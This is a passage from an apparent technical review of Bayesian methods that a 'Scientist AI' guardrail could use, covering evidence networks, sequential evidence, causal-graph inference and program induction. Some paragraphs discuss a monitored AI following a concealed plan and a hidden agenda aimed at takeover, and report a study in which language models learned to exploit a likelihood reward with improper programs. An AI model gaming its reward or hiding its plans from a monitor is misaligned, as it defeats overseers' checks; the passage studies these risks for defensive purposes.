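A classifier can compare theories without inferring their parameters or computing the likelihood. Niall Jeffrey and Benjamin Wandelt's *Evidence Networks* (2023) trains a network on simulated datasets, half from each theory, to recognise which theory produced them. The counting argument is the same as for amortized prediction. In the example of theories A and B, 50,000 simulations of each would produce the observed data 500 times under A and 2,000 times under B, so the right odds are 4 to 1 for B, which is the Bayes factor. The simulations already average over B's unknown constant. After training, comparing the theories on a new dataset takes one pass through the network.

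Training a network to classify simulations by theory works badly when two theories predict very different data, because the network can classify every simulation correctly without learning whether the odds are e^20 or e^50. Lehman, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ENFR*, reduce the difference the classifier has to learn. They first train a flow to imitate the simulated data, then train the classifier to tell the simulations from the flow's imitations. The flow's density and the classifier's correction together give the evidence for each theory, not only a ratio. For five theories of cosmic expansion, the version that handles all of them at once typically differed from nested sampling by 0.5 to 0.8 nats, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for the flow alone. On real observations from the DESI galaxy survey, it came within 0.4 nats of the conventional answer for every theory. But in a separate test on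 data with 512 or more dimensions, the classifier improved only slightly on the flow.

Comparing 1,000 theories in pairs would take about 500,000 classifiers, and *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) points out that separately trained classifiers can contradict each other, favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A. Lehman and colleagues' joint network avoids such contradictions because it gives each theory a single score. A Scientist AI would also have to take the theory itself as an input, since it could not retrain for every new theory.

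### Evidence from predictions made in order

There is a way to get the evidence without searching the parameters at all. By the rules of probability,

log p(data | theory) = Σ log p(record i | records before i, theory)

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. Under the theory that allows any bias, the first heads has probability 1/2, the second heads has probability 2/3 given the first, and tails has probability 1/4 given two heads. The theory's evidence is the product, 1/12, compared with 1/8 for the fair coin. Anyone who can predict each record well from the earlier ones can therefore compute the log evidence by adding up the log probabilities.

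Transformers are well suited to estimating marginal likelihoods because they already predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose a drug trial has 1,000 patients and each record takes 100 tokens. A network trained on trials simulated from a theory could read all 100,000 tokens in one pass and estimate the theory's marginal likelihood without MCMC or an explicit likelihood function.

Small errors add up over a sequence. At the loss of 0.020 bits per symbol that Chlon and colleagues measured for the smaller Qwen model, a network would understate the evidence by 5 bits over 256 symbols, a factor of about 35. The loss cancels if it is the same under both theories, but this is not guaranteed. The sum should also not depend on the order of the records when that order carries no information. *Position* (2026) cites work in which approximate Bayesian networks forgot earlier data, which would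 make the order matter. Developers can test for this by shuffling the records and comparing the totals.

The method helps a system at the scale of a language model only when the records fit in its context and it has not already trained on them. A Predictor that trained on a trial's results will predict them well under any theory, so its predictions no longer measure the evidence. During a single pass through the training data, the loss on each batch before the weights change measures how well the network predicts data it has not yet trained on, and summing these losses takes no extra compute. But that sum scores the network and its training procedure as a whole, so using the entire corpus to compare two theories of how reliable newspapers are would take a separate training run for each.

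We can use the identity to check Bengio and colleagues' Predictor on new data. Suppose the Predictor rates theories A and B equally likely. It then predicts 20 new records one at a time under each theory, and together the records are four times as probable under B. With the records in its context, the Predictor should give B a probability of 0.8. Any other answer is an error, and we can detect it without knowing which theory is true.

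### Arbitrary priors and poor predictions

The best-known objection to the evidence is that it depends on prior ranges that nobody has good grounds for choosing. If a researcher makes the range of each of the ten parameters ten times wider, the evidence falls by another factor of ten billion, while the theory's posterior, and hence its predictions, hardly change. With an infinitely wide range, the evidence has no meaningful value. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) covers this problem in its review of estimators.

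Lotfi and colleagues reply that this sensitivity is not a defect, because the evidence is the probability that a theory and its prior together would produce the data. That is the right quantity for testing fixed hypotheses such as general relativity, but they object to using it to predict how well a model will do after training.

Their clearest example has 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves of nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine, which can represent the true curve, and a model with only three, which cannot. After about 50 points, the larger model predicted new points better. But with all 100, the log evidence was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger, which gives odds of about 65 billion to one in favor of the worse predictor. The larger model did not have the higher log evidence until 297 points. A Bayesian average of the two would not help, because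 at those odds it gives almost all the weight to the smaller model.

The sequential identity explains the result. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the evidence is equivalent to scoring a model's predictions on held-out data for every split and adding up the scores. Some splits have almost no training data, and on those the larger model did very badly because its prior allowed strong high-frequency waves that the true curve lacked. Shrinking the prior on those waves as their frequency increased fixed the problem at every sample size.

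Lotfi and colleagues also ranked 25 image classifiers by their Laplace evidence. Evidence correlated positively with accuracy under narrow priors on the weights and negatively under wide ones, although the choice of prior barely affected accuracy. They propose a *conditional* marginal likelihood, which drops the predictions made from the first records. In the wave example, dropping the first 84 made the better model win by 28.9 to 11.45.

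ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection* agrees that the full marginal likelihood is "rarely the right choice for model selection", but argues that the conditional version is closely related to ordinary cross-validation and that every such criterion can fail. By contrast, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites theorems showing that a high marginal likelihood guarantees good performance on new data if the inference is accurate, though it says the debate is far from over.

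A Scientist AI can partly answer the charge of arbitrariness, because it bases a theory's prior on the theory's length. Suppose somebody sees the data and then narrows each of ten parameters to the right tenth of its range. The evidence rises by a factor of ten billion, but specifying which tenth adds about 3.3 bits per parameter, or 33 in all, which lowers the prior by about the same factor and cancels the gain. The length still depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, and Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question. If that choice changes the relative length of two theories by 20 bits, it changes their odds by a factor of about a million.

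The wave example is harder to answer. More data eventually overcome a poor prior over parameters, but a Scientist AI could feasibly score only theories that concern few records, and for those the early predictions count most. Dropping those predictions would discard part of the evidence, so the result would no longer be the posterior that the safety argument relies on.

### Theories that take too long to work out

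A theory's exact marginal likelihood doesn't depend on the computer that calculates it, but a Scientist AI's estimate would tend to be too low for theories whose inference takes a lot of compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is because such theories often give high probability to only a few configurations of the data, which an inference machine with limited compute may fail to find.

This is as dangerous for a guardrail as the scoring errors in a hybrid system. If theory B's consequences are hard to work out and the system estimates its evidence as 0.005 instead of 0.04, the estimated probability of harm falls from 0.3 to 0.07, below a threshold of 0.1.

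Limited compute can also make a false theory score too high. Suppose that, under some theory, 100 observed digits are the output of a program that would take a century to run. The theory's exact marginal likelihood is 1 if the program outputs those digits and 0 if it does not. A system that cannot run the program can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, so its estimate is 10^−100 either way. That is also the marginal likelihood of the theory that the digits are random, so the comparison depends only on the priors.

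Bengio and colleagues consider the bias a safety advantage for theories that contain a hidden agenda. Ten extra bits of agentic instructions lower such a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. Any inference used to plan a takeover also leaves less for accurate predictions, which lowers the likelihood. They call this a double penalty. But a guardrail sometimes needs to assign high probability to a complicated theory about an agent, such as one in which the AI system it monitors is following a long, concealed plan. Working out the consequences of that theory takes just as much computation if it is true, so the penalty lowers the probability the guardrail assigns to a real danger.

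Researchers could measure the bias by simulating data from each theory and recording the average log probability that inference machines of increasing size assign to those data. If a machine's probabilities add up to 1, its average approaches the true average from below. If a simple theory's score has levelled off while a complicated rival's still rises by one nat with each doubling of compute, the estimated odds between them are still changing, and a guardrail should give the rival more weight than its current score implies.

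## Inferring causal graphs

In the 2025 design for a Scientist AI, theories are causal graphs. Statisticians have worked on posteriors over such graphs since the 1990s, in a field called Bayesian causal discovery. This field is the nearest existing test of whether anyone can approximate a posterior over theories, but its problems are far smaller than a Scientist AI's. A typical problem has a few dozen variables, all measured, in a single table of data.

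### How many graphs there are

A causal graph cannot contain a loop, because nothing can cause itself, so researchers work with directed acyclic graphs. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs. Two of these are loops, so 25 remain. The number then grows faster than exponentially:

| Variables | Acyclic graphs | Time to score them all at a billion per second |
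|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 25 billionths of a second |
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10^18 | about 130 years |
| 20 | about 2.3 × 10^72 | about 7 × 10^55 years |

Twenty yes/no statements have only about a million combinations of values, but about 2^240 graphs could connect them.

### Scoring a graph

A graph's score is its prior times its marginal likelihood. For some models, the marginal likelihood has a simple formula with one factor, the *local score*, for each variable given its direct causes.

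Suppose ten records describe a pump. In five of them the bearing was hot and the pump vibrated, and in the other five neither was true. If vibration has no cause in the graph, its probability is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its local score is then 1/2,772, as for the coin with five heads in ten flips. If heat causes vibration, there is one unknown probability for hot bearings and another for cool ones. Each group of five identical outcomes has probability 1/6, so the local score is 1/36. Adding the arrow from heat to vibration multiplies the graph's score by 77. Priors usually penalise arrows, and one common prior divides the score by the number of variables for each arrow. With 20 variables, this arrow would still multiply the score by 3.9.

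Because the score is a product, a program can add up the scores of all graphs without listing them. Every acyclic graph has at least one variable that no arrow leaves. The program finds the total scores for small sets of variables first, then builds larger sets by adding such variables with every choice of causes from the smaller set, correcting for graphs counted more than once. Each variable is in the smaller set, newly added, or left out, so n variables give 3^n cases, each taking about n steps. At a billion steps per second, this takes about a minute for 20 variables, 70 days for 30 and 15,000 years for 40. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin et al., 2025) puts the practical limit at about 20 variables.

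### Walks over graphs and orderings

The oldest approximation is an MCMC walk that adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time. Each step takes little computation, because only one or two local scores change, but the walk tends to get stuck.

In 2003 Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller had the walk move through orderings of the variables instead. Causes must come before effects in an ordering, so no loop can form, and a program can sum over each variable's possible causes separately. One ordering therefore covers a huge number of graphs. But graphs with few arrows fit many orderings, so the walk gives them too much weight. With 20 variables, the graph with no arrows fits all 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, while a chain through every variable fits only one. Jack Kuipers and Giusi Moffa removed this bias in 2017 by arranging variables in layers so that each graph fits exactly one arrangement.

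Nikzad and colleagues went back to changing single arrows. On a network of 441 variables, an ordinary walk accepted only 0.017% of its proposals. Their program, Gibby, calculates how long the walk would stay on the same graph and skips ahead, which made it about 200 times faster on this network. It also occasionally redraws all the causes of a variable at once.

They compared Gibby's arrow probabilities with the exact ones on four datasets of 8 to 20 variables, one of them real. Even the least accurate probability soon came close to its exact value. BiDAG, a program that uses the layered arrangement, improved steadily only on the smallest dataset. On simulated data from networks of 56 and 233 variables, five Gibby runs agreed closely, while BiDAG's runs often got stuck in different places. No exact probabilities are available at that size, and all the Gibby runs started from the graph with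 no arrows, so they could have missed the same distant mode.

### Continuous relaxations

Other methods search over real numbers instead of graphs, so gradients can guide the search. DiBS, which Lars Lorch and colleagues introduced in 2021 and tested on up to 50 variables, attaches a list of numbers to each variable and uses these lists to compute a probability for every possible arrow. It adjusts several sets of lists at once to cover the posterior. A penalty discourages loops but does not rule them out. BCD Nets, from the same year, avoids loops by first choosing an order for the variables.

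*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis et al., 2022) tested DiBS and BCD Nets on real measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. About 1.5% of the graphs from DiBS contained a loop, and many others fitted the data very badly. BCD Nets produced only two distinct graphs in 1,000 draws, and both scored about 230 nats below the best graph a standard search found. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) uses a normalizing flow so that the probability of one arrow can depend on the others, and reports results competitive with five other Bayesian methods.

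### Building a graph one arrow at a time

Deleu and colleagues' own method, DAG-GFlowNet, uses the type of network that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI. Bengio also helped develop DAG-GFlowNet. The network starts with a causal graph that has no arrows, and at each step it either adds an arrow that does not create a loop or stops.

In the pump example, the three possible graphs are no arrow, heat → vibration and vibration → heat. With equal priors, their scores are in the ratio 1:77:77. The network should therefore stop immediately with probability 1/155 and add each arrow with probability 77/155. Training pushes it towards these values by requiring, for every graph G and every graph G′ with one more arrow,

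score(G′) × P_back(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = score(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

P_back assigns a probability to each graph that G′ could have come from. Here there is only one such graph, so its probability is 1, and both sides of the rule equal 77/155. Checking the rule is quick because it requires only the ratio of the two scores, which depends on one local score.

With five variables, Deleu and colleagues could score all 29,281 possible graphs and compute exact arrow probabilities. Across 20 simulated problems, the network's arrow probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones. On simulated problems with 20 and 50 variables, the network did about as well as MCMC and variational methods, though its results varied more with 50.

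Nikzad and colleagues found it much less reliable. It did reasonably well in some runs with 8 variables and poorly with 11, and the program froze with 17 or more. The freezing is probably a software problem, since Deleu and colleagues had run it with 50 variables. The inaccuracy may come from the amount of data. Nikzad and colleagues used 1,000 records for the simulated problems, ten times as many as Deleu and colleagues. Deleu and colleagues warn that training gets harder as data accumulate, because adding a single arrow can then change the score enormously. With 1,000 records, an arrow that improves the fit by 0.1 nats per record multiplies the score by about 10^43. A Scientist AI would face this problem with any theory that many records bear on.

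*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the method to also infer the strength of each arrow. Tristan Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), reports tests with up to 61 variables and treats checking the accuracy of posteriors that large as an open problem.

### Learning from simulated systems

DAG-GFlowNet must be retrained for every dataset. AVICI, which Lorch and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains one network on many simulated systems with known graphs, much as TabPFN learns from simulated tables. The network then estimates the probability of each arrow in the graph for a new dataset in one pass. The team trained it on systems of up to 50 variables and also tested it on systems of 100.

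AVICI estimates the probability of each arrow separately, which loses part of the posterior. For the pump, the correct probability is just under 0.5 for each direction. A program that draws the two arrows independently will produce a loop about a quarter of the time and no arrow another quarter, although the posterior probability of no arrow is below 1%. In 2024, Anish Dhir and colleagues proposed a network that avoids this by outputting whole acyclic graphs. Both teams tested mainly on simulated systems.

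### Eleven proteins

Real data with a known graph are rare, so researchers usually use the protein data that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. Its reference graph has 17 arrows and may be incomplete. The table gives Deleu and colleagues' results. Each number is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen true arrow above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

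| Method | 853 cells, one condition | 5,400 cells, including interventions |
|---|---|---|
| MCMC, single-arrow moves | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| DiBS | 0.518 | not tested |
| BCD Nets | 0.510 | not tested |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 0.541 | 0.700 |
| Exact posterior | not tested | 0.816 |

With one experimental condition, every method performed close to chance. Interventions with chemicals that act on particular proteins helped a lot. The figure for the exact posterior comes from an earlier study by Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, both approximations recovered much less than the exact posterior did, even with only 11 variables.

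### The largest Bayesian results

The largest recent result appears to be in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, where Han, Vo and Brown (2025) inferred a network of 521 genes from experiments that disturbed one gene at a time. On simulated problems with 500 variables, their method took about 46 minutes on three high-end graphics processors. Two earlier Bayesian methods ran out of time or memory on problems with more than 50 variables.

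The researchers reduced the problem by first estimating the total effect of each gene on every other. If one more unit of gene A raises B by 2 units, and one more unit of B raises C by 3, A's total effect on C is 6, even if the graph has no arrow from A to C. The program then samples the direct effects that could have produced the estimated totals.

This speed depends on the strong assumptions that all effects are linear and that every variable has its own intervention. Han and colleagues also set the prior partly from the data, and they report a probability for each arrow and an average graph, not the full posterior. On simulated data, those probabilities were somewhat too low, which is safer than too high for a scientist looking for real effects. Nobody knows the true gene network, so they checked whether the results repeated. The arrow probabilities had a correlation of 0.85 between parts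 of one experiment and 0.57 between two independent experiments. Errors caused by the linear assumption could also repeat, so this check could miss them.

Methods that return one graph can scale further. Several ran on the same 500-variable problems, one of them in 20 minutes without a graphics processor. *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (2026) is aimed at fields with tens of thousands of variables, but it recovers a single class of equivalent graphs. A guardrail would also need the probabilities of the rival graphs.

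### Directions that observation cannot settle

More computing power would not help choose between heat → vibration and vibration → heat. These graphs are *Markov equivalent*, meaning they imply the same independencies between variables, and *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) notes that observational data alone cannot distinguish such graphs.

If we add noise as a third variable, three graphs imply that heat and noise are independent once we know whether the pump vibrates: heat → vibration → noise, heat ← vibration ← noise, and heat ← vibration → noise. Data can distinguish these from heat → vibration ← noise, where heat and noise are independent until we know whether the pump vibrates. But if every pair among ten variables has an arrow, all 3.6 million ways of directing the arrows without creating a loop are equivalent.

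The usual scoring rules give equivalent graphs the same score, so an exact posterior keeps all of them. An experiment can distinguish them, for example by heating the bearing and seeing whether the pump vibrates. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the posterior to choose the most informative experiment. Some methods instead identify causal directions by making stronger assumptions, such as linear effects and noise that does not follow a bell curve, but their answers may be wrong if those assumptions are false.

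A Scientist AI would read reports of experiments, so its data would not be purely observational. For a new technology, though, the relevant experiments may not have been done yet. The correct posterior would then stay split between the causal directions no matter how long the system computed, and a guardrail should treat the harmful direction as a real possibility.

### Language models as a source of priors

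When the data can't distinguish between causal graphs, the choice depends on the prior, and language models could help supply it because their training text contains a lot of information about causes. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 chose the right causal direction for 97% of the pairs in a standard benchmark, such as altitude and temperature, compared with about 84% for the best earlier methods. They also found signs that the model had memorised part of the benchmark.

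If a language model's prior favors heat → vibration over the reverse by 95:5, the posterior will keep that split however many observations arrive. A mistake would last until somebody ran an experiment. The model may also have learned this preference from papers about the same data, so the system would count that evidence twice. When asked about pairs of variables, a model will correctly identify heat as a cause of noise, but that effect may be indirect, so the graph may not need an arrow between them.

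Han and colleagues' experiments show that a poor prior can do more damage in larger problems. They tested a prior favoring graphs in which a few hub variables influence many others on simulated graphs without such hubs. It improved accuracy with 50 variables but greatly reduced it with 150 or more. Before relying on a language model for priors, developers should check the probabilities it gives for causal relationships that scientists established after its training cutoff.

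### Sampling only the relevant part

Defenders can reply that a Scientist AI never needs the whole graph. Bengio and colleagues describe a world model that samples parts of a causal model. For a given graph, a statement matters to a query only if it is a direct or indirect cause of the queried statement or of something observed. If that leaves 20 statements, the exact calculation takes about a minute.

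Nikzad and colleagues' work partly supports the reply. Their program can discard sets of possible causes whose scores are provably too small to matter. On the 56-variable network, it discarded 99.9% of the sets it considered, and by their theorem this loses at most about 0.2% of the posterior. On a network of 109 variables, however, it had to keep 22% of the sets.

But their program already had a complete list of variables. A Scientist AI must find the relevant ones, and leaving one out can reverse the answer. Suppose the pressure in a tank is high half the time, and that opening a valve causes a leak 90% of the time at high pressure and 2% of the time at low pressure. Operators know this, so they made 95% of the recorded openings at low pressure. A fragment with only the valve and the leak gives a leak probability after an opening of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.06. If an AI agent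 opens the valve without checking the pressure, the probability is 0.46. More samples from the two-variable fragment would not correct the error. In the 2026 design, the Explainer would have to introduce pressure as a variable.

Researchers could test the reply in simulated worlds of 20 yes/no variables, where they can compute the exact posterior. For each query, the system would choose a fragment of 5 or 10 variables, and the researchers would compare its answer with the exact one. Some worlds should include a hidden common cause, like the pressure. The researchers could then enlarge the worlds to 1,000 variables. They couldn't compute the exact posterior there, but they would know each world's true graph, so they could simulate the action and measure the log loss of the system's predictions. The reply holds if fragments of the same size do about as well in the larger worlds. If the fragments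 have to grow with the world, they would soon exceed the 20 or so variables that exact methods can handle.

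## Theories written as programs and general-purpose inference engines

A causal graph links a fixed list of variables, while a program can loop, branch and create new variables as it runs. Programs can therefore express almost any theory that can be stated precisely, including any causal graph. *Bayesian program induction* treats each program as a hypothesis and estimates the posterior over programs.

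### A prior, a run and a search

The prior usually favours short programs, as in Bengio's proposal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) traces this choice to Ray Solomonoff, who proved that the total error of a predictor with such a prior has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the data. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop.

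The likelihood comes from running the program. Suppose a hidden rule picks numbers from 1 to 100, and the first example is 16. One program lists the 50 even numbers and another lists the 7 powers of two, so the example has probability 1/50 under the first and 1/7 under the second. If the powers-of-two program is five bits longer, its prior is 32 times smaller, and the even-number program is 4.5 times more probable after this example. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the powers-of-two program is 81 times more probable.

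The search is the hard part. With 20 instructions to choose from, there are 3.2 million programs of five instructions and about 10^13 of ten. A computer that tests a million programs per second would need three seconds to test every five-instruction program, four months for ten instructions, and a million years for fifteen. Changing one instruction often breaks a working program, so the scores of nearby programs give a random walk little guidance.

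### Searching before language models

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built Bayesian Program Learning, a system that applied program induction to handwritten characters. Each hypothesis was a small program that draws a character stroke by stroke, and the system learned its prior from other alphabets. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, it had to find the same character among 20 candidates. Its error rate was 3.3%, against 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network in the comparison. But the researchers had designed the drawing language by hand for this one task.

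*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) learns the language too. It starts with basic instructions and solves the tasks it can. It then turns recurring pieces of its solutions into new instructions and trains a neural network to predict which instructions a task needs. The new instructions shorten the programs, and the network narrows the choice at each step. If a ten-step program shrinks to five steps and the network leaves four plausible instructions at each, the search has 1,024 candidates instead of 10^13. The program for sorting a list of numbers shrank from 32 function calls to 5, and the system found it in under 10 minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the longer version would take more than 10^72 years.

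On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within 10 minutes before learning and 79.6% after. With the longer time limit of a 2017 competition, it solved 84.3%, while the competition's best entry solved 82.4%. Learning one domain typically took a day on 20 to 100 processors. DreamCoder's network learns to find the single most probable program for each task, which prevents it from spreading its probability over programs that do the same thing. The system keeps only the five most probable programs for each task, so it loses any rival theory ranked lower.

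### Language models as authors

A language model can write plausible programs without a special-purpose language. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) used language models to propose rules in English and translate them into Python, then weighed each rule by its prior and likelihood. With 50 to 100 proposals, the method closely matched people's judgments on the number task described above. DreamCoder considered 10,000 hypotheses and matched those judgments less well.

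In a harder test, people learned rules about coloured shapes from successive batches of examples. With 100 proposals per batch, Ellis's system explained 81% of the variation in their answers. Its accuracy came within 3% of theirs and was higher than that of GPT-4 answering directly. An MCMC search over logical formulas fitted people's answers slightly less well after about a billion proposals, and it could not represent two new rules that people learned quickly, including "shapes with the majority color".

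OpenAI does not reveal how likely GPT-4 was to make a given proposal, so Ellis could not calculate ordinary importance weights. Instead, he removed duplicates and weighted each remaining rule by prior times likelihood. The proposed rules then have the correct relative weights, however often the model proposes each one. On the shapes, a prior taken from a language model's raw probabilities depended too much on wording, and the system worked well only after Ellis fitted the prior to human judgments. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) reduces this dependence on wording by pooling the weights of programs that behave alike on a chosen set of inputs.

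*Large Language Bayes* (2025) applies a similar idea to statistics. A language model reads a plain description of a problem and writes many formal models of it. A program then does inference in each model and averages the answers, weighted by each model's marginal likelihood. The language model's distribution over formal models serves as both the prior and the proposal, so it cancels from the weights and doesn't need to be calculated.

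The marginal likelihoods are intractable, so the method uses a bound on each one. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) objects that the weights then depend on how a model is written. For instance, in the earlier example of the valve and its alarm, an approximation that treated the two as independent understated the log evidence by 0.223 nats. If the same theory is written with one variable for whether the valve is stuck and another for whether the valve and alarm agree, those variables are independent and the gap is zero. The second version would get 25% more weight than the first, although both make identical predictions.

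The averaging also assumes that one of the candidate models is adequate. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) drops this assumption and uses stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best predictions. Stacking can give weight to several flawed models, but its weights are not the probabilities that each model is true, and a Bayesian guardrail needs those probabilities.

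*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) runs sequential Monte Carlo over whole simulators, some hundreds of lines long. A language model revises each simulator using feedback on its fit, and TabPFN estimates the likelihood without separate training for each candidate. The researchers report better fits to data from neuroscience and pharmacology. They also prove that the population of simulators approaches the exact posterior as it grows, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods and proposals that match the prior, and their working system has neither.

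### Systems that keep only the winners

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, used GPT-4 to write and criticise statistical models. The system calculates a posterior over each model's parameters, but carries only the best-scoring models into the next round. It matched models written by human experts on 9 of 12 test datasets, which were variations on four real datasets. In a separate test, the neural network N-BEATS had lower error than the system on four of six time series.

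Background knowledge sometimes led to worse models. When the data were labeled as counts of peregrine falcons, GPT-4 chose a standard population-growth curve that could not represent the initial decline, and scored 31 nats below the expert model. Without the labels, it chose a polynomial that closed the gap. A system that had kept the polynomial as an alternative could have recovered even with the labels.

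Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, model video games with hundreds of small programs, each of which covers one rule, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. The system multiplies their predictions:

p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

Training chooses the weights θ that make the observed play most probable and deletes programs with low weights. Multiplying the programs' predictions works well when their rules cover different things, because a program whose rule doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability. Rival theories are combined differently than in a Bayesian average. If one program puts the probability of harm at 0.01 and another at 0.6, their average is 0.305, but their normalized product with weights of 0.5 is 0.11, because a low probability from either program pulls the result down.

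The system started with under 1,000 frames of demonstration play and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it scored −12.3. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored −21 after 100,000 steps and +17 after 20 million. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, the program-based system reached the first key in five of nine attempts, while PPO scored nothing after 20 million steps. The programs received a list of objects instead of pixels, and the researchers had to repair the object detector by hand for each game.

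*Code to Control* (2026) has a language model write a program for the player's strategy instead of a model of the game. The strategy scored +18 on Pong, while PoE-World scored −17 in the same comparison. Learning the strategy directly gave the better result, as direct optimization often does in end-to-end training, but a Pong strategy can't be used to answer other questions. An explicit model can still do better when its rules are easy to check. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a language model's code for the game of Connect Four, combined with a standard search, beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. All the language model calls in the paper cost about $2.

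| System | What it keeps | Posterior over programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | A handful of weighted programs per image | Yes, a small one |
| Ellis and colleagues (DreamCoder) | The five best programs per task | Only the top five |
| Ellis | All the distinct rules proposed, with weights | Yes |
| *Large Language Bayes* | An average over all the proposed models | Yes |
| Wahl and colleagues | A weighted population of simulators | Yes, approximately |
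| Li and colleagues | The best few models | No |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | One model made of many small programs | No |

The systems in the table that keep a posterior have worked on small problems, such as rules about shapes or a single dataset. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, notes that models written as code are easy to verify and reuse but that developers have to build a new one for each environment.

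A model trained to write high-scoring theories can also learn to exploit the scoring. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for the marginal likelihood of their programs. Within the first few training steps, the models learned to write programs whose probabilities for all possible data do not add up to 1. For example, a theory that gives heads and tails each a probability of 0.9 assigns any sequence of ten flips a probability of 0.35, about 360 times what a fair coin gives it. The researchers restricted the programming language to block such theories, and their checkers rejected every type of exploit the models had found. A Scientist AI that learns to generate theories in proportion to their scores would have the same incentive, and theories written in ordinary sentences are much harder to check.

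### Engines for any model

Once a theory is written as a program, a general-purpose engine can do the inference. *Attention for Inference Compilation* (2019) explains that the user of a *probabilistic programming language* writes an ordinary program with two extra kinds of statement. One draws an unknown value at random, and the other fixes an observed value. For theories A and B, the program would pick a theory, draw B's constant if it picked B, observe the data and then draw whether harm occurs. The engine should return a probability of harm of 0.3.

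Church, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2008, accepts any program written in a version of Lisp. A typical engine for such a language changes one random choice, reruns the program and uses the MCMC rule to decide whether to keep the change. Stan accepts a narrower range of programs. It requires unknowns to be continuous so that it can use gradients and run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with automatic tuning. A Stan user therefore can't make the choice between theories A and B an unknown and has to write out the sum over the two.

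Pyro, which Uber released in 2017, fits variational approximations to models that may contain neural networks. Users can write the family of approximate posteriors themselves. Gen, from MIT, lets users build the inference algorithm from ready-made parts. Both leave some of the inference work to the user because a fully automatic method is often too slow.

Part of the slowness is overhead, which engineers can remove. *Swift* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) translated probabilistic programs into specialised machine code and ran inference 12 to 326 times faster than other engines. A larger part comes from structure that a general method does not exploit, such as the chain of 40 yes/no statements in the first section.

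Experts also rewrite theories to make inference easier. A standard example, which Li and colleagues used as a test, estimates the effect of exam coaching at eight schools. The right step length for a sampler depends on how much the effects differ between schools, and a step that suits a spread of 10 points is 100 times too long for a spread of 0.1. Statisticians therefore describe each school by how many spreads it lies from the average, a number whose scale stays the same. This leaves the theory unchanged but makes the sampler run much better. For a model of predators and prey, Li and colleagues found Bayesian inference too difficult, so they fitted a single set of parameters by gradient descent.

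### Networks that serve many queries

*Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) trains a neural network on data simulated from a user's program. The network then proposes values for the program's unknowns, and importance sampling corrects the proposals. The paper reports large speedups on tasks that include reading distorted text. The method accepts almost any program, but a new network must be trained for each one.

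Simformer, which Manuel Gloeckler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a diffusion model that learns all of a simulator's variables together and can answer many types of query about them. With ten variables, each of which can be given, asked about or left out, there are 58,025 types of query. *GenSBI* (2026) explains that Simformer switches between queries by marking which variables to hold fixed and which to infer. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) reports that Simformer gave consistent answers about a predator-prey model even when the observations came at irregular times.

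*Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024) introduced the Amortized Conditioning Engine, which also lets a user change the prior without retraining. It performed about as well as specialised methods in every area tested, so generality does not always reduce accuracy. But like other amortized networks, it is unreliable on data that differ from its training simulations, and it is hard to scale to many unknowns. So far, users can change the prior for only a few unknowns, and only if the prior is smooth and treats them as independent.

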